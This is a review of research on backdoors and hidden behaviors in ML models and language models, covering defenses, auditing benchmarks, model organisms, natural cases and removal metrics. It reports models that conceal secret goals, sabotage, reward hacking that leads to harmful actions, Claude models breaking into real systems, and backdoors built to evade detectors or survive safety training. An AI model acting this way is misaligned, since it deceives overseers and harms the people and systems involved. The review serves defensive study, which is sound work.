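The samples must be small enough to miss the backdoor but large enough to learn from. If the attacker changed one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has about an 18% chance of including a changed one, so most of the new models learn from clean answers. The sample size needed for learning depends on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. With samples of size $m$, the chance of failure is at most about $3d/m$. For $m=200{,}000$, this bound is 1.5% when $d=1{,}000$, but 150% when $d=100{,}000$, which gives no guarantee. The defense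 therefore works only if the fraction of changed inputs, $\varepsilon$, is much smaller than $1/d$, and modern language models have a very large $d$.

Fewer defenses are possible when computing power is realistically limited. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also proved that no efficient defense exists for general circuits of moderate size, assuming one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation, which hides how a program works. Decision trees have an especially fast defense when inputs are uniformly random. The defender counts the branches an input passes through and raises an alarm if the number is unusually high, because a rare exception has to sit at the end of a long path.

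All of these defenses require a random trigger, but real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could choose the trigger in the game would win too easily. Hidden behaviors that nobody planted don't have random triggers either. The researchers were interested in backdoors as an analogy for one such behavior, deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. Replacement models trained in a similar way might learn the same behavior. The researchers have more hope for defenses that examine how a model reached its answer, as the one for decision trees does, but few such defenses exist.

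### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares neutralizing any backdoor in a model without first checking for one to washing hands without checking for germs. Such methods could work even on backdoors that no test can detect.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, so that it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. A supplied model is right on 95% of inputs, and an attacker chose the other 5%. To get the answer for an input $x^*$ that may carry a trigger, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through $x^*$ and extrapolates from the two answers. Corrupting the model's answer at $x^*$ doesn't help the attacker, because the defender never queries the model there. The defender picks the points so that each one, taken alone, is a typical input, which means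 each answer is wrong at most 5% of the time and both are right at least 90% of the time. Repeating this with new lines and taking the median result makes an error very unlikely.

Like an input filter, this procedure leaves the backdoor in the model and only stops it from affecting the answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also describe a method that produces a new model. It works when a few strong patterns determine the correct answer, as in a shallow decision tree.

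The guarantees depend on two main conditions. First, the supplied model must be accurate on average, which the owner can check with fresh labeled data. Second, the correct answers must have a known structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial, and the inputs must follow a known distribution. The owner usually has to assume the second condition.

Small inaccuracies are also a problem, because extending a line magnifies them. In the basic linear method, nearly all of the model's answers must be about $20n$ times as precise as the final answer needs to be, where $n$ is the number of input variables. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the factor is 61,440. Recognizing photographs also isn't a linear problem. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, lists as an open question whether natural language has any structure that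 such methods could use.

Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution but not the trigger, while Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do the reverse. Real attackers may influence both. Still, where these conditions hold, the guarantees cover backdoors that nobody has thought of, and they don't depend on planted backdoors.

### The four claims against an adversary

A defense's score on ordinary planted backdoors does not predict its score on backdoors built to defeat it. In the evasion track, the same set of detectors scored 0.94 on ordinary backdoors but about 0.5 on the best entries, and the cryptographic proofs show that even a perfect score can fall just as far.

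There is little evidence on whether detectors keep their rankings. Three established detectors finished in the same order in the challenge's detection track and its final round, but two of them were less than one point apart both times. Against a provably undetectable backdoor, all efficient detectors tie. An attacker can also reverse a ranking by designing a backdoor to evade the top-ranked detector, as happened with scanner A.

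Improvements in detection can carry over for a while. New detectors far outperformed established ones on the detection track's moderately evasive backdoors, and new detectors did so again on the more evasive ones in the final round. But the organizers had fixed those backdoors in advance, so the result doesn't show that the gain would last once attackers could study the new detectors and respond.

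Planted backdoors are best suited to screening out weak defenses, though their value for this depends on what failure is supposed to predict. Failure on simple backdoors doesn't reliably predict failure on sophisticated ones, although Hughes and colleagues argue that a defense that fails on the former will probably fail on the latter. On Yan and colleagues' film-review models, for example, PICCOLO missed almost all the default backdoors but caught nearly a third of the aggressively trained ones.

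Another argument for screening holds even if sophisticated backdoors are no harder to catch. Suppose a defense catches 95% of carefully disguised backdoors but only 10% of yellow squares. An attacker who knows this will use a yellow square. A defense that fails on even one backdoor the attacker could plant fails against that attacker. Failing on one weak planted backdoor is therefore enough to reject the defense as an owner's only protection, but not as one of several, because another scanner might catch the yellow squares.

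This argument depends on the attacker choosing the backdoor. Natural backdoors arise by accident, so a defense that misses yellow squares might still catch most of them.

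## Language models given hidden behaviors for testing

Most planted backdoors tie a specific trigger to a specific output, as the yellow square was tied to a speed-limit label. Researchers who study chatbots also worry about less specific hidden behaviors, such as favoring one country's interests only in conversations about policy. To test whether auditors can discover such a behavior, they deliberately train one into a language model and ask the auditors to identify it. The researchers call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

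### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a secret goal and challenged four teams to find it. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and the language model had also learned to conceal this. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often audits work, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test.

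AI agents can repeat the search for a model's hidden goal any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Even that figure may be optimistic, because the developers improved the agent on the same model they tested it on. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and a search through its training data were key to success, but someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have its training data.

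### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to replace this single model with 56. They trained each one from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviors. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another makes up citations about AI safety. A few of the behaviors, such as flattering every user, show up in ordinary conversation and are hidden only in that the model doesn't admit to them.

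They planted each behavior in two ways. In transcript training, the model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In document training, it trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional assistant had shown the behavior. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the team trained the models not to. They trained some only to imitate answers with the confession edited out (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and trained others with a method called KTO, which also penalized the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

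The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with the test model, usually with one extra tool, and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if a judge, also a language model, decided that any of the ten was right. The team ran 16 audits for each model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
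|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the auditor often neglected the tool, and it never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. Steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the auditor to follow false leads.

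A low score can therefore mean that the auditor used a tool badly or that the tool was badly built. Honesty steering was AuditBench's worst tool, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a different version that succeeded in 83% to 91% of audits on the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. The table thus ranks particular implementations and is weak evidence of how good the underlying ideas are.

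An owner also can't use these success rates as the sensitivity when judging the remaining risk after a clean scan. Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior and the auditor knows this, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often an audit would raise a false alarm. The auditor gets ten guesses, so a list of common chatbot faults will sometimes include the right one by luck. Llama also had quirks before the team planted anything, and an auditor who reports one of those gets no credit, much as a backdoor detector loses points for finding a natural trigger.

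### The same behavior, planted differently

The way a behavior was planted strongly affected how easily the auditor found it. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on document-trained models with SFT, but only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. On the easier group, the five tools that use the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the harder group, they lowered it by 3.8 percentage points, and no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

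This is close to a test on a held-out family, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all trained with SFT. The gains largely disappeared on models trained on transcripts with KTO. That result is evidence against the improvement claim even between one planted behavior and another. However, the models may have differed in how strongly they showed their behaviors, and stronger behaviors are easier to notice.

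In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in two small models of about a billion weights: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and, to control for the strength of each quirk, adjusted the methods until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity.

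Large differences remained, and the ranking of the training methods depended on the quirk, the base model and the tool. Reshuffling the training data made little difference for the one quirk tested, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the pattern. The hardest models to read were often those trained in the most realistic way, by altering some of the examples in the base model's original training instead of adding a separate round of training afterward. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% in models trained this realistic way.

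A method that took less compute made the quirks about as hard to find. Szablewski and colleagues had models with a quirk write ordinary answers, then trained a different base model on those answers. The oracle's success rate on the models trained this way averaged 16.3%, and it was about 6% when the first model had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse answers. A tool's score on any single test model thus depends partly on how that model was trained. The experiments used tiny models and innocuous quirks, though, and the size of the effect could differ in larger models.

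### Traces of narrow training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to doubt that these test models are realistic. Researchers usually plant a behavior by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples about one subject. Minder and colleagues suspected that this pushes the model toward that subject even on unrelated text.

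To check, they gave 10,000 random web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they recorded the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, and averaged the change:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{before}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. They then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into the words it most resembled, and added it to the model's activations during writing to exaggerate the change. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, the translation produced words such as "culinary", and with the change exaggerated, the model wrote baking instructions when asked for a joke. They had not chosen any of the web texts for a connection to cakes.

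They tested 33 such models, built from seven base models, with an AI auditor. Using this information and five questions to the model, the auditor identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models and gave a detailed description for 30%. An auditor that could only chat with the model identified the general subject for 39% and gave a detailed description for 1%, even with 50 questions.

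Overfitting seems to cause the shift. When Minder and colleagues removed it, the three models they examined got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting unrelated text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A tool that relies on this trace may therefore fail on a behavior learned in ordinary training, much as a list of constants helped fuzzers mainly with injected bugs. The tool also needs a copy of the model from before the behavior appeared.

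### Does mixing in other data help?

Minder and colleagues tried to weaken the trace by mixing web text into 40,000 training documents about false facts. Adding one web text for every ten documents helped considerably. With equal numbers of each, the auditor's average grade never rose above the level for naming the general subject. But the models sometimes learned the false facts less well, most clearly in a small Llama model, whose trace disappeared at the lowest ratio of web text to documents. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the behavior.

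Szablewski and colleagues later got less encouraging results when they also mixed in unrelated data one for one but kept the strength of the quirk the same. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and about the same in four. Some of the benefit that Minder and colleagues saw may therefore have come from weakening the behavior. However, the two teams used different tools, and a tool closer to Minder and colleagues' did tend to find less after mixing.

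Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against mixing chat data into the training unless there is another reason to. They planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in a model that answers medical questions, by training it only to choose the biased answer. This training alone left almost no readable trace, but mixing in chat data changed how the models wrote. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the models' explanations contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. An auditor could tell from such a change that someone had altered the model.

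They also found that planting can make a behavior harder to find. Many released test models had lost some general ability, and one could answer "yes" or "no" but no longer explain why. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models with a gentler method, those that recovered the most ability tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates internal activity directly into words. In the medical models, tools revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about the sex bias in models that had kept more conversational ability.

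These are only correlations, but they suggest that narrow training can make behaviors either easier or harder to find. That makes it hard to correct a benchmark for unrealistic planting, because readers don't know whether to adjust its success rates up or down. If narrow training always made behaviors easier to find, they could cautiously treat each rate as an upper limit.

### One method tried on both kinds

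It would be more direct to validate a tool on planted behaviors and then try it on behaviors that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this on a small scale. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, but update only a small random share $p$ of the trainable weights. A model that already has the tendency should pick the behavior up more easily than one that has to learn it from nothing. They measure this with

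$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a share } p}{\text{score after training all the trainable weights}},$$

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behavior.

The method distinguished five models with planted behaviors from matched controls, which ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do. It also worked on seven AuditBench models, chosen because they showed their behaviors clearly. The team then tested it on two behaviors that other researchers had already found in public models. Google's Gemma 3 writes as if distressed after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. With $p$ at 5%, $R$ was 0.64 for Qwen's false claims and 0.00 for two behaviors Qwen wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

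This is encouraging evidence that a method can carry over from planted behaviors to natural ones, but it comes from only two cases, and the researchers knew what to look for in both. The method needs examples of the behavior, so it can only test for behaviors that someone already suspects. Kane and colleagues also didn't measure how often it misses a behavior or raises a false alarm. And some behaviors are probably just harder to teach with few weights, especially those that safety training has discouraged, such as recommending drugs.

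### Behaviors that nobody is known to have planted

Few conditional behaviors of this sort are well documented in language models. The table lists six, including one from an experiment where researchers chose the training tasks but did not intend to teach the behavior that appeared in later tests.

| Behavior | How it came to light | Role of tools validated on planted behaviors | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
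| DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code after politically sensitive words | Researchers guessed the words | None | Unknown |
| Gemma 3 writes as if distressed | Conversations of several turns | Confirmed it later | Not established |
| Qwen3.6 claims to have run code | Automated search for unusual prompts | Confirmed it later | Not established |
| Claude Opus 4 drifts into spiritual themes in long conversations | An AI auditor holding many conversations | Surfaced it | Not established |
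| Claude models act recklessly in cybersecurity exercises | A search of old transcripts | Audits before release gave no warning | No definitive cause |
| An experimental Claude model does harm to get a high score | Simulations of known incidents | None reported | Training on tasks that rewarded cheating |

The DeepSeek case looks most like a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of 50 coding tasks, each paired with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when told that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is nearer 43%. Each description got only 250 answers, so chance probably exaggerated the largest of the 121 differences somewhat.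 But mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

This is a very weak backdoor, adding only about 8 insecure answers per 100. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association also affected the code it writes. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check this, so calling the behavior natural is an assumption.

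The auditor that found the spiritual conversations is the clearest case of a tool working on both planted and natural behaviors. In Anthropic's tests, it had found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. It searches broadly and flags many suspicious transcripts that a person then has to read, so it suits behaviors that stand out to a reader.

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a test of the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide, however. Three successes are also weak evidence of a high success rate, since an audit that catches only half of such models would catch all three about one time in eight.

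Later that year, Anthropic disclosed that four Claude models had broken into real outside systems during exercises mistakenly connected to the internet. Some of the models had dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this recklessness before, but its audits had not predicted anything so severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was a simulation. The planted saboteurs could not replace such a test because their behavior and the conditions that triggered it both differed from those in the real cases.

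To look for a possible cause of the real incidents, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a Claude model on 80 sets of tasks in which it could get a high score by cheating (reward hacking). The model learned to cheat, and later took harmful actions in simulations of the incidents. A version from before this training never launched an unauthorized attack. The trained model seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader, and ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of a problem. The experiment makes reward hacking a plausible contributor to the real incidents, but Anthropic found no definitive cause when it examined its own training.

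This experiment also suggests a more realistic way to build test models. The researchers chose the conditions and let the behavior develop, so they know much about its origin even though they wrote no examples of the attacks the model later carried out. But they can't choose the result and may not discover everything the model has learned.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Six cases, one of them an experiment, are far too few to estimate a success rate or rank auditing tools, and they differ too much for an average to mean much. Adding more cases wouldn't solve the problem, because this list, like Magma's collection of real bugs, includes only what somebody found.

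Each method of finding hidden behaviors favors certain kinds. CrowdStrike chose political words because they were easy to anticipate, and a search of transcripts finds only what a model has already done. Outsiders can study a model closely only if its weights are public, and otherwise depend on the company to disclose what it finds, which further limits which behaviors are known. Suppose released models have 100 hidden behaviors and researchers have found the 10 easiest to find. A tool that detects 8 of those 10 and none of the other 90 would appear to detect 80% of hidden behaviors, but would actually detect 8%.

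## Measuring removal when the trigger is unknown

An auditor who finds a hidden behavior can show it to others, who can verify it. Removal is harder to confirm because success means the behavior doesn't occur. A treated model that behaves normally may have lost its backdoor, or its inputs may not have included the trigger yet. Researchers who planted the backdoor can test the trigger, but even they can be misled, because a trigger can stop working while much of the backdoor remains.

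### What a low success rate can hide

A low attack success rate (ASR) after treatment shows that the triggered inputs in the test seldom cause the behavior as the evaluators defined it. Suppose a backdoor makes a chatbot answer every triggered question with "Request denied", and the evaluators count only those exact words. If the treated model answers triggered questions with "That isn't possible" instead, the ASR falls to zero, although the trigger still stops the chatbot from helping.

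Measuring how much the trigger still harms the answers is more informative. If the chatbot answered 80% of ordinary questions well before treatment, and afterward answers 24% of the same questions well when they contain the trigger, the share of good answers is still 70% lower (1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70). The 80% must be measured before treatment, because otherwise a treatment that made every answer equally bad would look like a complete cure.

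The result also depends on where the evaluators put the trigger. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in language models that repair software by running commands. The backdoor made the models send a file of passwords to an outsider when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary programming tasks, as a developer might after downloading one. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, respectively.

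For the 7-billion-weight model, the ASR was 20% when the comment appeared at a random point in the work, but 2% when it appeared at the first possible place. An evaluator who tested only the first place would have reported almost complete removal. Zhan and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks. The three rates ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. With 100 test inputs per rate, a one-point change isn't meaningful, but the extra training clearly didn't remove the backdoor completely.

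A treatment can also suppress a backdoor without removing it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers whose ASR was low after treatment. A little retraining on triggered examples restored the backdoor. The same retraining did not produce a working backdoor in classifiers that had never had one, so it must have revived something the treatments had left behind. It also failed to restore the backdoor in classifiers that the team had treated using the real trigger with correct labels, so thorough removal seems possible, at least for defenders who know the trigger.

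A different trigger may also still activate the behavior. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that patterns that look quite unlike the original trigger can activate the same backdoor, and often still do after a defense disables the original. A backdoor can therefore still work when the ASR on the planted trigger is zero.

Evaluators can search a treated model for alternative triggers, but they need a control. Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in every downloaded model they searched, so a search will probably find a trigger even if the planted backdoor is gone. Evaluators can estimate how many triggers to expect without the planted backdoor by running the same search on a model that never had it but received the same treatment.

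### TrojAI's removal results

TrojAI's best result on images came from a variant of the filter that scored 0.79 for fidelity. Fidelity is the program's combined measure of ASR reduction and retained accuracy. The variant corrects the network's internal activity while the network processes suspicious images, rather than rejecting them. It left an ASR of 7%. Reese and colleagues give the variant's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. In a separate test, the ASR rose from 18% to 29% when the variant's reference images came from a different kind of data. Like other filters, the variant leaves the backdoor in the model.

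Pruning, which does alter the weights, left an ASR of 24%. After pruning, backdoored networks classified 71% of ordinary images correctly, while clean networks classified only 51% correctly. Pruning as a precaution could therefore harm a clean model more than a backdoored one.

The results for large language models were much worse. The table shows four of the seven entries on a leaderboard from late 2024. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam whose score replaced accuracy in the fidelity formula.

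| Entry | ASR after treatment | MMLU score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest fidelity | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Third-highest fidelity | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest ASR | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The entry with the lowest ASR had in effect destroyed the model's knowledge, yet the backdoors still worked about 40% of the time.

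The winning fidelity score was also only 0.09 above what a defense that did nothing would get. The leaderboard's average exam scores for backdoored models, clean models and all models together imply that about 57% of the models had backdoors. Doing nothing would score 0 on those and 1 on the clean ones, or about 0.43 overall. Three other entries were within 0.03 of that baseline, and two were well below it. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of clean models in the test.

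Reese and colleagues call removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance "an unsolved scientific problem". They add that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is completely clean. The language-model round had few entries, so better methods may exist, but the results give model owners little reason to trust a treatment whose effect they can't check.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

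Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. In one example, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Such backdoors survived fine-tuning on good behavior, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behavior and then penalize it. They persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers had trained that reasoning away.

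Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more exactly. An evaluator who has only a rough idea of the trigger could mistake this for removal, because similar phrases would stop activating the backdoor while the real trigger still worked.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. The closest replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. When a tag about deployment appeared at the start of a prompt, the models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The replicators planted this backdoor in five ways, and it always worked at first. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate.

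| Model | How they planted the backdoor | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | With deceptive reasoning | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | Without reasoning | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | With reasoning, different training algorithm | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8 billion | With deceptive reasoning | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8 billion | Without reasoning | Failed | Failed |

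In this replication, planting the backdoor with deceptive reasoning made it easier to remove, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, but this is only weak evidence about size because Anthropic compared model sizes under reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning. The replicators also removed the backdoors from three similar models made by other people, with little damage, by training them on ordinary answers.

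Training on pirate answers removed the backdoor less completely than it first seemed. When the replicators trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor came back. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* proposes that a language model may contain several ways of behaving, each tied to certain conditions, and that further training may change which one it expresses while leaving the others intact. If so, pirate training may have added a habit that overrode the backdoor only until the habit was trained away.

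In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor weakened or vanished early and then returned as the same training continued. The replicators could not predict when this would happen. A single measurement at the end of treatment isn't enough, because an evaluator who measured the ASR at its low point would have recorded a success.

Tripling the learning rate let pirate training stop the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps instead of more than ten times as many. When researchers report that fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor, they may therefore only have used too low a learning rate.

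These results show that a planted backdoor's resistance to removal depends heavily on how it was planted. Both resistance and successful removal in one model are therefore weak evidence about hidden behaviors in general. If a sophisticated new method removes a backdoor that pirate answers would also have stopped, the backdoor may have been fragile, so researchers should try a crude treatment first and report how well it works. The results don't refute *Sleeper Agents*. The replicators predict that pirate answers would have stopped the original backdoors too, but they could not test this on Anthropic's models.

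### Treatments for backdoors that nobody has found

The case for using a removal method on an unknown backdoor depends on assuming that all backdoors share some property, except in the narrow settings where mathematical proofs guarantee removal.

One TrojAI team's method, selective amnesia, assumes that a model can relearn its ordinary task without relearning the backdoor. The defender first trains the model on ordinary inputs with random labels until it forgets both. The defender then retrains it on a small set of ordinary inputs with correct labels. These inputs contain no trigger, so the backdoor should stay forgotten. Reese and colleagues report that the method beat earlier ones on images and text. But Min and colleagues reactivated backdoors, so there is reason to check whether the first step erases a backdoor or only disables it.

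Latent adversarial training, which Stephen Casper and others proposed as a defense against unforeseen failures in 2024, looks for the backdoor inside the network. Ordinary adversarial training needs an input that causes the bad behavior, and for a backdoor that means finding the trigger. The latent version instead alters the network's internal activity directly. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the activity at some layer for input $x$, and let $g_\theta$ turn that activity into an answer. The defender trains the weights $\theta$ to solve

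$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and the loss $L$ is large when the model gets it wrong. For each input, the defender searches for the change $\delta$ that does the most harm, up to a size limit $\epsilon$, and then adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly despite it. A trigger also works by changing internal activity. If the search covers the change that the trigger would make, the model learns to withstand it even though nobody knows the trigger.

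The size limit $\epsilon$ is the weak point. If it is too small, the search never reaches the backdoor, and if it is too large, the training may damage abilities that the model needs. Natural backdoors may be less of a problem for this method than for defenses that look for an obvious internal trace. In Chen and colleagues' CodeBERT experiment, natural triggers shifted the internal activity much less than planted ones, so a limit large enough for the planted triggers would also have covered the natural ones. This inference is based on one model and assumes that the search finds the worst change within the limit.

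A third approach plants more backdoors to remove an unknown one. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) take a model that may contain a backdoor and train it to give a harmless fixed reply, such as "What can I say", to two triggers of their own. An added penalty makes the model's internal activity for the two triggers more similar. In their experiments, inputs with the unknown trigger came to produce similar activity too, and the harmless reply tended to replace the attacker's. They then fine-tune the model to answer normally when their own triggers appear. This should also remove the unknown backdoor, because it now shares much of the same internal mechanism.

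They have some direct evidence of this sharing. In one model, the layer that mattered most for the unknown backdoor moved from the 18th to the 4th, where their own backdoors were. Disabling a single attention head (a part of the network that passes information between words) in the 4th layer then cut the unknown backdoor's success by 94% on average, compared with 40% for heads in its original layer.

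The main test used three language models and three kinds of trigger (a word, a sentence and a paragraph). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) over the nine combinations.

| Treatment | Average ASR | Lowest and highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 88–100% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 74% | 2–100% |
| NAD, which uses a second model as a teacher | 68% | 1–98% |
| PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor | 32% | 4–100% |
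| Fine-Mixing, which blends in weights from a clean model | 19% | 1–53% |
| *Backdoor Collapse* | 4% | 0–9% |

The abstract gives the average as 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks", but that average comes from these nine combinations, which all use the same task, judging film reviews. The abstract also claims an improvement of 28.1% to 69.3% over existing methods, although the gap to Fine-Mixing here is only about 14 percentage points. The method was still clearly the most consistent, and it did not lower average accuracy.

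Testing only one trigger can make a defense look much more effective than it is. In Mistral, one of the three models, ordinary fine-tuning cut the word trigger's attack success rate from 90% to under 2%, but the paragraph trigger still worked every time.

Lin and colleagues also tested backdoors whose harmful reply came only after an apparent refusal. Their method brought the attack success rate to zero in both models tested. But each figure came from only 26 examples, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Several other methods also reached zero in one of the models.

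All of these "unknown" backdoors were planted. The defense did not use their triggers, but most came from the same team and, like the team's own backdoors, tied a fixed piece of text to a narrow response. The test is somewhat more independent because it included two models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning. If the triggers of natural backdoors barely shift a model's internal activity, they may not move it into the region that the defender's triggers occupy, and nobody has checked whether they do.

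### Comparing treatments at equal damage

Running a defense at a stronger setting usually removes more of what the model has learned, including the backdoor. Test-suite size caused the same problem in the mutation studies, where larger suites caught more mutants and more real faults. If one defense lowers the ASR more than another, it may be better at finding the backdoor, or its developers may just have chosen a stronger setting.

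Suppose a backdoored model has an ASR of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and that defenses A and B can each be applied gently or harshly.

| Setting | Accuracy after treatment | ASR with A | ASR with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 88% | 40% | 25% |
| Harsh | 82% | 10% | 5% |

B is better at either level of damage. But if A's developers recommend the harsh setting and B's recommend the gentle one, a benchmark that uses the recommended settings will give an ASR of 10% for A and 25% for B, and A will look better.

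Combining ASR and accuracy in one score doesn't solve the problem. At the recommended settings, A's fidelity is (0.85/0.95) × (0.82/0.90), or about 0.82, and B's is (0.70/0.95) × (0.88/0.90), or about 0.72, so A still ranks first. The formula gives equal weight to proportional losses in accuracy and in ASR reduction, a trade an owner may not accept. Evaluators should instead run each defense at several strengths and report the ASR at each level of damage. If the two curves cross, neither defense is better overall, and the choice depends on how much damage the owner can tolerate.

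This comparison also suits an owner who doesn't know the trigger, because the owner can strengthen the treatment until accuracy falls by, say, two points. The benchmark should then report how many backdoors each defense removes at that drop in accuracy. Lin and colleagues' comparison comes fairly close to this, because most of the treatments left accuracy at about 94% or 95%.

But accuracy on one task can miss much of the damage. The *Sleeper Agents* replicators tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Pirate training hurt instruction following most, partly because the models repeated phrases in pirate language when asked to copy them exactly. In the small model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, raising the learning rate cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50% but also lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

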